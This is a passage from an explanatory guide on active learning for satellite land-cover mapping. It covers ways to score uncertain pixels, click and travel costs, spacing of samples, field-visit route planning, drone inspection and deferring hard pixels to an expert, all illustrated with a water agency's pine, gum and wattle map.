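If the agency queries anything larger than a pixel, it has to turn many scores into one. The usual options are the sum, the mean and the maximum, and they can each pick a different winner. Here are three invented candidates with their entropy in nats:

| Candidate | Pixels | Entropy of its pixels | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square inside a doubtful stand | 100 | 0.5 everywhere | 50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
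| Square across a sharp forest edge | 100 | 1.2 in 20 pixels, 0.1 in the rest | 32 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Large superpixel of fairly clear forest | 400 | 0.2 everywhere | 80 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Ranking candidates by summed per-pixel uncertainty selects the large superpixel only because it is large. When all candidates are the same size, the sum and the mean give the same order. Ranking by the mean selects the doubtful stand, while ranking by the maximum selects the edge.

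Edges score high because the model detects features of two classes there. *MetaBox+* (Colling, Roese-Koerner and colleagues, 2020) reports high entropy along the outlines of objects and often low entropy inside them, which it links to the general overconfidence of neural networks. Squares chosen by entropy therefore mostly straddled outlines, even when the model had misclassified a whole object.

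Wu and colleagues consider it a mistake to score superpixels by their mean uncertainty, because the mean dilutes the effect of a few very uncertain pixels. For example, a background superpixel that touches a surgical instrument may have a few such pixels along the shared edge. Its mean is low, so an annotator never sees it. If superpixels are scored by their maximum instead, the annotator labels both the instrument and its surroundings, and the network learns the boundary between them.

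They compared the two ways of combining scores, the mean and the maximum, for five selection methods, three networks and four datasets. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against labels, as a percentage of the best possible area. On average, the maximum scored 72.7 and the mean 71.5, but the difference varied by dataset. On Pascal VOC, the methods averaged 73.6 with the mean and 76.0 with the maximum, while random selection averaged 75.6. Choosing by uncertainty was therefore worse than choosing at random with the mean, and only slightly better with the maximum. On Cityscapes, random selection averaged 62.5 and both options reached about 67.

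Other options are meant to stop large classes from dominating. *Better than Average* (2026) describes scores that average the uncertainty within each predicted class and leave out the background. In the catchment, that would mean one average each for pine, gum and wattle, with "other cover" excluded. But the classes come from the model's map, so wattle mapped as gum counts towards the gum average.

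Research on detecting bad segmentations offers limited guidance. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) mentions that mean confidence has a bias related to how much of the image the object fills. *U-SEG* (2026) leans towards combining scores over the whole image, but found no uncertainty measure that was clearly better than the others.

### Counting clicks instead of pixels

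The share of pixels labelled is a poor measure of labelling effort. An annotator outlines a region by clicking once at each corner of a polygon, so a ragged edge takes many clicks. Selecting regions by entropy favours edges, so it also favours the regions that take the most work to label.

Mackowiak and colleagues could measure labelling effort in clicks because Cityscapes records where its annotators clicked. With small squares, labelling 10.0% of the pixels was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, but those pixels took 33.8% of the clicks, more than squares chosen at random needed. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict how many clicks each part of an image would need. For every possible square, the software summed the entropy and the predicted clicks, scaled both sums to between 0 and 1, and combined them into one score. With this score, the segmentation network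 reached 95% of full accuracy with 17.1% of the clicks. It would have needed 14.7% if the click counts had been known exactly.

Ranking squares by entropy per click can reverse the order given by entropy alone. Suppose one square has a mean entropy of 0.6 and needs 40 clicks, and another has 0.4 and needs 10. The first ranks higher by entropy, but it has only 0.015 per click, compared with 0.04 for the second. With 400 clicks, an annotator could label ten squares like the first or forty like the second.

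The exact formula matters too. The *CEREALS* result came from multiplying information I by one minus cost C:

score = (1 − C) × I

If clicks per square range from 0 to 50 and entropy is already on a scale from 0 to 1, the square that needs more clicks has a scaled click count (C) of 0.8 and a score of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The other square has a scaled click count of 0.2 and a score of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The researchers also tried I ÷ (1 + C), where I is the entropy. This formula gives both squares 0.33.

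Colling and colleagues replaced entropy with a model that predicts how well each object on the map matches the truth, which required 30 extra images with full labels. They estimated clicks by simplifying the predicted outlines and counting the remaining corners, instead of using a second neural network. They also counted clicks slightly differently, adding those that name the class and leaving out the four that mark the corners of each square. The table gives the share of all pixels and clicks that each method needed to reach 95% of full accuracy on Cityscapes, with an older network (FCN8) and a newer one (DeepLabv3+).

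| Choice of squares | FCN8: pixels | FCN8: clicks | DeepLabv3+: pixels | DeepLabv3+: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.6% | 34.5% | 18.5% | 22.0% |
| Entropy | 10.1% | 44.6% | 5.0% | 19.6% |
| Entropy and estimated clicks | 13.5% | 40.1% | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| *MetaBox+* | 17.8% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 10.5% |

Entropy needs roughly a third as many labelled pixels as random selection, but it needs more clicks with the older network and only slightly fewer with the newer one. With the newer network, including the estimate of labelling effort cut the clicks from 19.6% to 10.3% for entropy, but only from 14.5% to 10.5% for predicted quality. These are averages of three runs, which varied noticeably with the newer network.

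Clicks are a good measure of the work of drawing outlines, but the agency's annotators label single points. They spend their time finding the right photograph and comparing seasons, so minutes per point would be a better unit. Click counts also leave out the travel costs of field visits.

### Why the top of the list repeats itself

On the burned slope, neighbouring pixels have nearly equal scores, so they reach the top of the list together. Cai and colleagues point out that a deep network uses a wide area around each pixel, so adjacent regions give it largely the same context. A second label in the same patch therefore improves the network much less than the first.

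In their counts for Cityscapes, with a budget of 4,000 squares, entropy selection clustered the labels in 1,689 images, while random selection spread them over 2,197.

The simplest fix is a non-overlap rule, which Mackowiak and colleagues used. The software takes the best square, discards every candidate that overlaps it, and continues down the list. This also prevents two annotators from labelling the same pixels, but it can still select adjacent squares.

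Minimum spacing goes further. In the catchment, the analyst could take the highest-scoring pixel, remove everything within 200 m, and repeat with the pixels that remain. Cai and colleagues use a softer version that penalises closeness without forbidding it. Each square's score is its entropy, scaled to between 0 and 1, plus a distance term of 0.5 if the square lies within one square's width of a chosen or labelled one, and 1 otherwise. A neighbour with a scaled entropy of 0.95 therefore scores 1.45, which ranks it above a distant square with an entropy of 0.40 (1.40) but below one with 0.50 (1.50).

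With this rule, the network reached 95% of full performance using 8.4% of the pixels on Cityscapes and 5.9% on Pascal VOC. In a separate Cityscapes test with 4.2% of the pixels, mIoU was 59.3 with random selection, 63.1 with entropy and 64.3 with entropy and spacing, so most of the gain came from entropy. On Pascal VOC, entropy without spacing did worse than random selection because it chose many neighbouring squares from the same large object. These percentages count pixels rather than clicks, so the saving in work is probably smaller than the reduction in labelled pixels.

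Spacing squares further apart doesn't always help. Rewarding squares for being as far apart as possible reduced mIoU on Cityscapes with 2,000 squares from 51.2 to 44.5, because the rule favoured remote squares that the model already handled well. Widening the penalty zone also reduced performance on Cityscapes, where rare, small objects such as traffic lights may stand close together. An agency looking for small stands of wattle has the same problem, because a 200 m spacing rule could skip the second stand in a valley.

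Clustering compares what the pixels look like, so it can also catch duplicates that are far apart. *Hierarchical Semi-Supervised Active Learning for Remote Sensing* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole satellite and aerial images that each have one label, such as "airport". The method groups similar images, ranks the groups by total uncertainty and selects the most uncertain image in each of the top groups for labelling. On three datasets, it passed 95% of the accuracy of training on all the labels while using 8%, 4% and 2% of them. The model also trained on its own confident predictions for the unlabelled images, so clustering accounts for only part of this result. The analyst could similarly group the burned slope's 9,000 pixels into 50 types of regrowth and label a few of each.

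### Starting with very few labels

Uncertainty scores are least reliable early on, when the model has learned from only a few labels. Kim and colleagues studied an extreme case in which images had an average of one labelled pixel each after ten rounds. Their method separates coverage from uncertainty.

The method starts with a diffusion model, a network already trained on other photographs to generate images by removing noise. The model can therefore describe each pixel with a long list of numbers before anyone labels anything. In the coverage stage, an algorithm picks the 50 pixels in each image that best represent the rest, pools the pixels from all images and keeps the most representative half. In the uncertainty stage, the method adds noise to each image several times and scores each remaining pixel by how much the predictions disagree, plus the entropy of one prediction. People then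 label the pixels with the highest scores.

Averaged over four datasets of streets, bedrooms and general scenes, mIoU after ten rounds was 28.1 with random selection, 29.7 with entropy, 34.7 with the margin and 37.1 with the two-stage method. Selecting by margin alone, without a coverage stage, therefore gave most of the two-stage method's improvement over random selection.

Combining coverage with uncertainty doesn't always help. In a separate comparison on CamVid, a set of driving images, adding the coverage stage raised the result from 25.3 to 30.8 with entropy and from 31.3 to 32.8 with the margin, but lowered it from 24.6 to 22.8 with the disagreement score BALD. For longer runs, the researchers dropped the coverage stage after round ten and continued with the margin alone, because the remaining errors were mostly near boundaries. That schedule reached 90% of fully supervised accuracy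 after 21 to 47 rounds, depending on the dataset, with at most 0.007% of the pixels labelled.

The agency's 200 labels also make this a low-budget case. A sensible plan would be to spread the early labels over different types of land and use the margin to choose later ones. These tests used photographs shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, so the plan needs a trial on satellite data.

### Letting people look for the errors

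All these methods select places where the model is unsure. De Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues (2026), in *iSAGE*, argue that the most valuable pixels are the ones where the model is confident and wrong. These pixels, like those in the sunflower field classified as wheat, have low uncertainty scores, so ranking by uncertainty puts them last. A person looking at the image can often spot them.

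In their system, an annotator sees the model's current map laid over an aerial image and clicks on pixels that are clearly wrong. Each click labels only that pixel, not its neighbours. The model then trains on all clicks so far, with each pixel it still gets wrong counting five times as much as one it gets right. The annotator reviews the new map and clicks again. In the experiments, the researchers allowed at most one click per class per image in each round, and ran five rounds after an initial set of labels.

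One test used images of Brasília at 24 cm per pixel, with cars, roads, buildings, permeable ground and background as the classes. The model reached an mIoU of 74.8 with 0.04% of the pixels labelled, compared with 76.9 with every pixel labelled and 69.6 with randomly chosen points. When models were trained on one class at a time, the score rose over the five rounds by 46.6 points for cars but only 9.7 for permeable ground, so later clicks are best used on small objects.

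The other test used the Vaihingen images:

| Labels | Share of pixels | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on visible errors | 0.011% | 76.8 |
| Every pixel | 100% | 76.7 |
| Random points | 0.011% | 66.6 |
| Highest-entropy points | 0.011% | 66.4 |
| Highest-entropy points, 100 times the budget | 0.95% | 67.9 |

Entropy was no better than chance, even with a perfect answer to every query. This is the strongest evidence so far against relying on an uncertainty map alone, but the comparison has weaknesses. The entropy rule took the single most uncertain pixel per class in each image, which usually lies on an edge, where the Vaihingen masks are known to be inconsistent. The annotator was free to avoid edges, so part of the 10-point gap may come from the annotator clicking on unambiguous pixels, whether or not the model was confident there. De Carvalho and colleagues left measuring the model's confidence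 at the clicked pixels for future work, and did not test the margin or a spacing rule.

They accept that the argument covers only uncertainty calculated from a single model's own probabilities. They think ensembles and tests for unfamiliar inputs could find some confident errors, but are unsure how many.

The pixel counts don't include the work of searching for mistakes. Over the initial labels and five rounds, an annotator made 29,052 clicks on 1,000 Vaihingen images, an average of fewer than five per image each time. Before every set of clicks, someone had to look over the whole image. The researchers expect this to be less tiring than outlining everything, but did not time it. Only one person annotated the Brasília images, so the results there may depend on that person's skill.

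People don't always choose better places than a formula does. *BALD-SAM* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) uses disagreement scores to place each next click for the Segment Anything Model, which outlines an object after a user clicks on it and refines the outline after further clicks. The scores led to better results than recorded human clicks over the sequence of clicks in 8 of 14 categories. These clicks adjust one outline and don't retrain the model, but placing them also involves choosing where a person's attention should go.

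The analyst could spend part of each session labelling low-margin pixels that are spaced apart, and the rest scrolling through high-confidence parts of the map to look for obvious mistakes. Scrolling can reveal a golf course misclassified as pine, but it won't reveal misclassified gum if gum and pine look identical in the photograph.

### When the annotator is a file

Most of these savings were measured in experiments without human annotators. Mackowiak and colleagues used a "robot user", a program that answers each query by copying the label from an existing mask. Colling and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues also used benchmark datasets that already had complete labels, as did the entropy and random baselines in *iSAGE*. Simulation makes such comparisons affordable because one project can run hundreds of training cycles without paying annotators.

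Looking up a label in a mask is instant and always gives an answer, whereas a person may take ten minutes over a difficult pixel and then say that it could be either species. But a person can also notice that a class is missing, which a lookup can't do. This was the decisive step when the analysts of the Rondônia map recognised the flooded forest as wetland.

The simulated answers also follow the same conventions as the test data, because the same annotators drew both under the same rules. The simulation leaves out the mistakes real annotators make, which are probably most common where the model is also uncertain. If a person mislabels 5% of randomly chosen pixels but 25% of the most uncertain ones, 200 labels would add 10 errors to the training set under random selection and 50 under uncertainty selection.

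A small trial before the main labelling would compare flagged pixels with random ones. Two people independently label the same 50 flagged and 50 random pixels, record the time each pixel takes, and may answer "can't tell". Pixels that neither can identify go on the field crew's list.

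## Planning field visits

After the sorting and the trial labelling, the water agency's field crew has a list of places that people could not identify from photographs. The list includes the 5,000 pixels in shaded stands where pine and gum look the same. These pixels cover only half a square kilometre, but the stands lie in different valleys, so the crew chooses which to visit based on travel time as well as the uncertainty map.

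### What only a visit can settle

Photo-interpretation works for classes that a person can recognise from above, such as water or cropland. In *Definition of Effective Training Sets for Supervised Classification of Remote Sensing Images*, Demir, Minello and Bruzzone (2014) consider ground surveys mandatory for detailed classes. Tree species and crop types are often detailed classes in this sense. Two cereals of the same height may look identical in an aerial photograph but be easy to tell apart from the edge of the field.

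A visit can also show what grows below the canopy, though the model may be unable to use that information. *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning With Lookahead* (Persello, Boularias and colleagues, 2014) used a forest inventory from south-eastern Norway in which surveyors had measured 2,407 trees. Only 1,001 of them could be found in the aerial images, partly because some stood below the canopy.

Natural England, the government's nature adviser, deals with this mismatch in Living England, its national habitat map, by having surveyors record habitats as they appear from above, so that the labels match the satellite's view. If the agency's crew finds wattle seedlings under mature pines, the training label should therefore be "pine", and the seedlings should go in a separate note for the clearing team.

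### Season, position, permission and records

Timing matters most for crops, because a surveyor has to arrive between planting and harvest. Surveyors can visit trees later, but fire or felling may change the stand if the gap between the image and the visit is long.

The recorded position has to be accurate enough for the pixel size. If a crew stands at the centre of a 10 m pixel and its phone records a position 8 m too far east, the label ends up on the neighbouring pixel. The crew can avoid most such errors by recording points well inside a uniform stand. The Norwegian images had pixels as small as 0.4 m, so the surveyors needed much better equipment. They located the centre of each plot with a pair of satellite receivers, one of which corrected the other, and then measured the direction and distance to every tree.

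Landowners can refuse access to whole stands, so the agency should ask their permission before it plans the route. The Living England team works with local field staff to keep data collection within access permissions, according to Natural England's *Living England from satellite imagery to a national scale habitat map* (2022).

*Field Guide Procedures*, the United States Geological Survey's guide to checking cropland maps, lists printed high-resolution images, a compass, a GPS receiver, a camera and the class definitions as equipment. It allows 10 to 15 minutes per site and advises reviewing local information and imagery before leaving. Class definitions matter when several crews share the work, and Defourny, Jarvis and Blaes drew on reports from 24 research sites to set common ones in *JECAM Guidelines for cropland and crop type definition and field data collection*. Radiant Earth Foundation's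 *Ground Referencing Guide* specifies which details to store with each label so that others can use the data.

For the catchment, a record could hold:

- the position and its estimated error
- the date and time
- the main species in the canopy, and any second species with its rough share
- whether the crew stood in the stand or looked at it from a distance
- photographs, including one looking up at the canopy
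- "can't tell" or "not reached", where that is the truth

### Counting hours instead of labels

Suppose one remote stand is worth 10 points to the model and takes five hours to visit, including travel and work. Four stands in another valley are worth 4 points each. Travel to that valley and back takes three hours, and the work at each stand takes half an hour.

| Trip | Points | Hours | Points per hour |
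|---|---|---|---|
| One remote stand | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Four clustered stands | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 | 3.2 |

Suppose a team can spend a day visiting either one remote stand worth 10 points or a cluster of four stands worth 4 points each. Ranking the stands by points alone would put the remote one first, but the cluster gives 16 points, 60% more for the same day's work, if its stands differ from one another. If they are all the same plantation, later visits add less. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the cluster is worth 10 points and the two trips tie. A sensible plan should therefore weigh how uncertain the model is at each site, how much the sites differ and how long the trip takes.

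Demir and colleagues built a method around these three. The first step keeps the 80 most uncertain candidates, using a measure much like the margin. The second picks five of them to visit, by looking for the lowest value of

score = λ × time + (1 − λ) × similarity

Similarity is the average resemblance between the chosen pixels in the image data, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Time comes from a road map and an elevation model:

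time = time to reach the first site + walking time between sites + labelling time × number of sites

The first term covers walking back to the car, driving to the road point nearest the site and walking the rest, or walking the whole way if that is quicker. Demir and colleagues assumed 6 km/h on foot, 50 km/h by car and two minutes per label.

The method was tested on satellite images of Trento, in northern Italy. On an area of about 1.4 by 2.2 km, it reached 94.7% accuracy after seven hours of simulated fieldwork. A method that considered uncertainty and similarity but not travel needed 20 hours for similar accuracy, and one that considered uncertainty and distance but not similarity needed 14 hours.

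The researchers then repeated the test as if each pixel were ten times wider, which stretched the area to about 14 by 22 km. After ten hours their method had 92.1% and random selection 87.0%. The method that ignored similarity, which made short journeys to similar places, had 85.6%.

On the larger area, with a simpler search for the best five sites, a low λ (the weight on time) gave 94.1% accuracy from 142 labels in 101 hours. A high λ gave the same accuracy from 242 labels in 37 hours, because the sites were closer together. Desk labelling involves no travel, so a rule that saves labels at a desk can waste days in the field.

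These savings may not carry over to the catchment. The classes on the first Trento image were water, asphalt, field, forest and bare soil, which a person could probably label from the 0.7 m image without a field visit. Two minutes per label is also optimistic for telling pine from gum on a steep slope. If each label takes 15 minutes, the 100 extra labels take 25 hours instead of just over three, and the saving falls to about 42 hours.

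A simpler approach is to limit each round to one part of the map. In *An Effective Strategy to Reduce the Labeling Cost*, Demir and Bruzzone (2014) let the user set the size of the area, find the area of that size with the most uncertain and varied pixels per square kilometre, and choose all the round's sites there. An agency without route-planning software could do this by eye.

### Looking several stops ahead

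Choosing one stop at a time can produce a poor route even when the rule accounts for travel time. In the example, the first clustered stand gives 4 points for 3.5 hours, or 1.1 points per hour, so the remote stand looks better at 2.0 points per hour. But each further clustered stand adds 4 points for another half hour. A planner who looks three stops ahead sees 12 points for 4.5 hours, or 2.7 points per hour, and drives to the cluster.

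Persello and colleagues formalised this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. In their forest survey, the parts were:

| Part | Meaning in the survey |
|---|---|
| State | The sequence of trees on the route so far, which ends where the expert is standing |
| Action | Going to one more tree and labelling it |
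| Cost | Travel time from the last tree, on foot within a plot and by car between plots, plus 10 minutes for the label |
| Reward | 0.8 × expected usefulness of the label − 0.2 × cost, with the terms scaled to a common range |

A label's expected usefulness is higher if the model has a small margin at that tree and the tree looks unlike those already on the planned route. The species that the expert will find is unknown in advance, so the planner ignores it. The value of a plan is the sum of its next three rewards, with later ones counting slightly less:

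value = R₁ + 0.9 R₂ + 0.81 R₃

The software compares three-stop plans, but the expert visits only the first stop of the best one. The model then retrains with the new label and the software plans again from the new position, so the expert needs a laptop or tablet in the forest. A second version replaces the weights with a time limit and looks for the most useful set of labels the expert can collect within, say, 30 minutes. Persello and colleagues think this suits real surveys better, because a crew can more easily say how much time it has than what weight to give travel.

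The task was to separate pine, spruce, birch and other species. With the three-stop plan, the model reached its top accuracy of 92.6% after 50 simulated hours. Always going to the nearest unlabelled tree took about 80 hours, choosing by uncertainty alone took 150, and random selection took 340. Uncertainty alone had given the best accuracy per label.

The reduction from 80 hours to 50 is the fairest measure of the time saved, since it is relative to nearest-tree selection, which Persello and colleagues regard as close to normal practice. Under random selection, the simulated expert went back and forth between plots for single trees, which a real crew would never do. The test trees stood in the same 20 plots as the trees available for labelling, and the model's inputs included each tree's coordinates, so the model would probably be less accurate in a forest without any labelled plots.

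*Optimizing field data collection for individual tree attribute predictions* (Malek, Miglietta and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to predicting tree diameter and biomass, and measures fieldwork by distance travelled. Random selection required about 28 km of travel for diameter and 30 km for biomass. The paper reports more accurate predictions with less travel using its own method.

### One trip, planned before any answers arrive

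Both methods assume that the model can retrain between stops or small batches, so they don't suit a survey whose whole route is fixed in advance. For that case, Betti and colleagues start from an existing survey and ask where a small extra budget would most improve a map of the whole country.

Their tests used three dense datasets: soil acidity in Togo (23,683 places), household consumption in India (63,356), and both tree cover and population density in the United States (97,876). They hid most of the labels and simulated a typical survey by taking clusters from two of Togo's five regions, ten of India's 28 states or five of 48 American states. Additional clusters cost more outside those areas because of travel and training new survey staff.

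They then compared several ways to spend the extra money. The default was more clusters in the regions already surveyed. "Cheapest first" bought as many clusters as possible, and "random" drew clusters from anywhere, whatever their cost. Their own method balanced the sample across groups of places, which could be administrative units or sets of places with similar satellite images. It maximises

U = −½ Σ γ ÷ √n − ½ ÷ √N

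where n is the number of labels in a group, γ is the group's share of the population and N is the total number of labels. The square root builds in diminishing returns. If a group has 100 labels, 25 more reduce 1 ÷ √n from 0.100 to 0.089. If it has four, the same 25 reduce it from 0.500 to 0.186. An expensive district with few labels can therefore be a better purchase than a cheap one with many.

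The table gives R² averaged over ten runs. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. An R² of zero means the model does no better than predicting the average everywhere.

| Task and extra budget | Before | Default | Cheapest first | Random | Balanced by administrative unit | Balanced by image type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, soil, 500 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
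| India, consumption, 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| US, population, 500 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| US, tree cover, 500 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Some form of balancing had the highest average in 13 of the 16 combinations of task and budget, and tied for the highest in one. Random clusters did best in the Indian case in the table, and the default did best at the smallest budget for American population density. Balancing by image type was best or joint best at every budget in Togo. Random clusters often beat both the default and cheapest first in Togo and India, so a few scattered clusters can be better than many close together.

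The margins are small, though, and many are within one standard deviation. The best kind of grouping also changed from task to task, so a planner who must choose one in advance would do somewhat worse than the 13 wins suggest. The gains in Togo shrank as remote regions became more expensive. The real Togolese survey doesn't measure soil acidity, so Betti and colleagues drew on discussion with the agriculture ministry and preliminary tests on related data when they recommended balancing by image type.

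Betti and colleagues did not test uncertainty scores, but other researchers have, with mixed results. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (Soman, Aiken and Rolf, 2022) simulated choosing people to survey by model uncertainty or by the model's performance on subgroups. None of these methods improved on uniform random sampling.

Stumpf, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-guided sampling to improve digital soil maps*, mapped silt and clay in a 4.2 km² catchment in central China. They used the uncertainty of an initial map to find candidate areas for new samples, then checked how well existing samples covered the terrain in each one. Adding samples there reduced average uncertainty by 31% for silt and 27% for clay compared with the initial map. It also performed better than adding the same number of random samples from the whole catchment.

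The method in China combined uncertainty with coverage, which may explain its success. A model trained on two regions can be confidently wrong about the other three, so its uncertainty map is a poor guide to a whole country. Within one small catchment, however, the first samples probably covered most conditions. The water agency could therefore group valleys with similar imagery, divide the stops among the groups, and use uncertainty only to choose stands within each group. None of these studies tested exactly that combination.

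### How far apart the stops should be

The earlier 200 m spacing rule was a guess, which a semivariogram can replace with a measurement of how quickly the ground changes with distance. For every pair of pixels a given distance apart, the analyst squares the difference between their values, averages the squares and halves the result to get the semivariance. If two pairs 100 m apart differ by 0.02 and 0.04 in reflectance, the semivariance at 100 m is (0.0004 + 0.0016) ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 0.0005. The semivariance usually rises with distance and then levels off at a distance called the range, beyond which the value of one pixel no longer helps predict the value of another.

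*Spatially explicit active learning for crop-type mapping from satellite image time series* (Kaijage, Belgiu and Bijker, 2024) used this to discard uncertain samples that lay too close together. The range was 418 m in May and 905 m in July, so the spacing depends on which image is used.

In the Netherlands, their method selected 97 samples and the map reached 80% accuracy, compared with 169 samples and 82% for ordinary active learning. In Belgium, it selected 223 samples and the map reached 60%, compared with 327 samples and 63%. Their method therefore used 43% fewer samples in the Netherlands and 32% fewer in Belgium, with accuracy two and three percentage points lower, respectively.

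Some classes lost far more. In Belgium, spacing cut the samples of vegetables, herbs and ornamental plants from 47 to 22, and the share of these fields mapped correctly fell from 57% to 10%. A class that varies a lot from field to field may need neighbouring samples, so the agency should relax the spacing for wattle if it is both rare and variable.

### Labels from street-view photographs

A photograph taken from a passing car can sometimes replace a visit to a roadside field. *CropSight* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Street View images from four farming regions of the United States. It finds images next to cropland, keeps those from the growing season and identifies the crop. It also estimates its uncertainty so that users can discard doubtful answers. A second model then outlines the field on a satellite image with 3 m pixels, so one photograph can label the whole field.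 Crop identification was about 97% accurate.

This method uses the uncertainty score to discard doubtful photographs, whereas active learning uses it to choose what to label. Discarding them keeps the labels clean, but it probably also removes unusual fields, which a model may need most. Coverage is also uneven, and Liu and colleagues had to leave out cotton and tomatoes in California because there were too few images. In Illinois, where farmers typically alternate maize and soybeans, last year's photograph would give the wrong crop for this year's satellite image. The method would help the water agency along its valley roads but not on the slopes above.

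### Drones and robots

A drone can reach some slopes that a crew can't, but its battery limits how much it can inspect. In *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes*, Sharma and Motai (2026) asked where a drone should go if it can visit only a few sites. They trained five classifiers and scored each pixel by the share of classifier pairs that disagreed. If three classifiers choose pine and two choose gum, six of the ten pairs disagree, and the score is 0.6.

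The drone's camera covers a square of ground, so the software scores whole squares. It picks the square with the highest total uncertainty, sets the uncertainty of the pixels inside to zero, and repeats until it has chosen the allowed number of sites. This procedure provably captures at least 63% as much uncertainty as the best possible choice of the same number of candidate sites.

On seven test scenes of farmland, wetland and towns, the most uncertain tenth of pixels had 2.6 to 7.9 times the error rate of the whole scene. Fifteen sites covered up to 57% of the errors, 1.7 to 18 times as many as random or regular flights over the same area. Picking the highest-scoring squares that didn't overlap worked just as well, so the benefit came from adding up uncertainty over the camera's view.

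Sharma and Motai had to restrict the search to land that the dataset's makers had labelled, because disagreement across the whole scene was highest on unlabelled ground, where the researchers could not check whether the map was wrong. An agency has no labelled area to limit its search, so its drone might spend the day over quarries and field edges unless the analyst first masks them out. The researchers also aimed to check a finished map, and did not test whether the inspected sites would improve the next model.

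Other planners choose the flight path as they go. *Active Informative Planning for UAV-based Weed Mapping using Discrete Gaussian Process Representations* (2026) describes one that scores possible paths by their length and the uncertainty along them, flies to the first point of the best path and then plans again. This is the same look-ahead idea as in the Norwegian forest. The test used a simulated drone, with square images cropped from an existing aerial mosaic. *Multi-UAV Active Sensing with Information Gain-based Planning and Belief Fusion* (2026) compares this kind of planning with random and back-and-forth flights, and its real-world test also uses existing drone images.

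### What goes wrong on the ground

Counting travel time pushes visits towards roads. Demir and colleagues' formula favours a stand beside a track over an equally uncertain one on a ridge, so a strong weight on time can produce a training set of roadside trees, which may be younger, thinner or of a different variety. The analyst can check whether the planned stops are much closer to roads than the flagged pixels as a whole and, if so, reserve a few stops for the interior. The dissimilarity index described earlier can also show which valleys the route would leave poorly covered.

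Crews can't reach some flagged pixels, for example because of a locked gate or a flooded river. Without a backup, a crew will usually label the nearest stand it can reach, which may be a kind the model already maps well. Listing a backup for each stop in advance helps, chosen from the same group and with a similar uncertainty score. The original pixel should stay flagged and be recorded as "not reached", because deleting it would make the map look more certain than it is.

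A crew that arrives after the harvest may find only stubble or a different crop. The recorded date lets the analyst match a label to images from the right season, and "no crop visible" is a better entry than a guess. Visits meant to measure the map's accuracy need their own probability sample, since stops chosen for high uncertainty would make the map look less accurate than it is.

### How much testing has happened in the field

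Almost all the savings in this section come from simulations on existing labels. Demir and colleagues left a real collection campaign for future work. Persello and colleagues ran their simulation on a finished inventory, in which two experts had spent about a day on each plot, and they point out that their method would require new survey protocols. The simulations leave out delays from rain, getting lost or waiting for landowners. These delays are likely to be worse on remote routes, so they might increase the advantage of clustered stops, but none of these studies measured them.

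The soil study in China is an exception, because its team collected extra samples where the first map was uncertain. Living England is another, much larger exception. Its team built an application that helps direct surveyors to areas where the model needs more information, and the Royal Geographical Society's *Living England habitat map* reports more than 80,000 ground-surveyed records and an overall accuracy of 87% across 16 habitat types. Targeted visits are therefore workable on a national scale. However, the accuracy figure covers the whole programme, so it doesn't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of having so many records.

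## Deciding which pixels an expert should settle

Most of the field crew's labels help improve next season's map, but Monday's clearing team needs some answers now, so the agency defers some pixels to a botanist. The best pixels to defer are often different from the best ones to query for training labels.

The burned slope is a good place for queries, because a few labels there would improve the map over a large area. But the agency won't clear the slope this year, so nobody needs the botanist's answer for any particular pixel there. Labelling a lone, odd-looking stand beside the town's water intake would do little to improve the model's predictions elsewhere, but the team has to know the species before it starts cutting, because gum stumps usually sprout again unless someone treats them and pine stumps generally don't.

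### Why a threshold can pick the wrong pixels

The simplest rule sends the expert every pixel whose uncertainty score passes a threshold. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that can abstain. The rule uses only the model's uncertainty, so it doesn't account for how often the expert is right.

Suppose the botanist works from photographs and has time for 100 pixels before Monday. The model is most uncertain in the shaded stands, but the botanist struggles there too. In young stands the model does better, and the botanist rarely goes wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

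| Pixels | Model right | Botanist right | Extra correct answers if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in shaded stands | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 100 in young stands | 80 | 95 | 15 |

Without the botanist, the map is correct at 140 of the 200 pixels. The threshold rule sends the shaded stands to the botanist, which raises the number of correct pixels to 150. Sending the young stands instead raises it to 155.

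Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, turn this into a general ranking. For each case, they estimate the expert's error and subtract the model's. The model keeps the cases where the difference is largest, and people handle the rest. They tested this on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and the model on 4%. Dividing the cases between them cut the rate to about 3.5%. The model made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors' time on those was wasted. Part of the gain came from assigning several doctors to each remaining image.

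In that study, referring cases to an expert by uncertainty score alone also beat full automation, although separate estimates of human and model error did better. An agency with no record of its botanist's accuracy can therefore start with an uncertainty threshold and expect some benefit.

### A model with a "defer" output

Learning to defer trains the rule from examples instead of setting a threshold by hand. Each training pixel needs the image data, the true class and the expert's own answer. The aim is to minimise the errors of the model and expert together. For one pixel, the joint loss is

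joint loss = [model keeps the pixel and is wrong] + [model defers and the expert is wrong]

where each bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule under this loss defers whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class.

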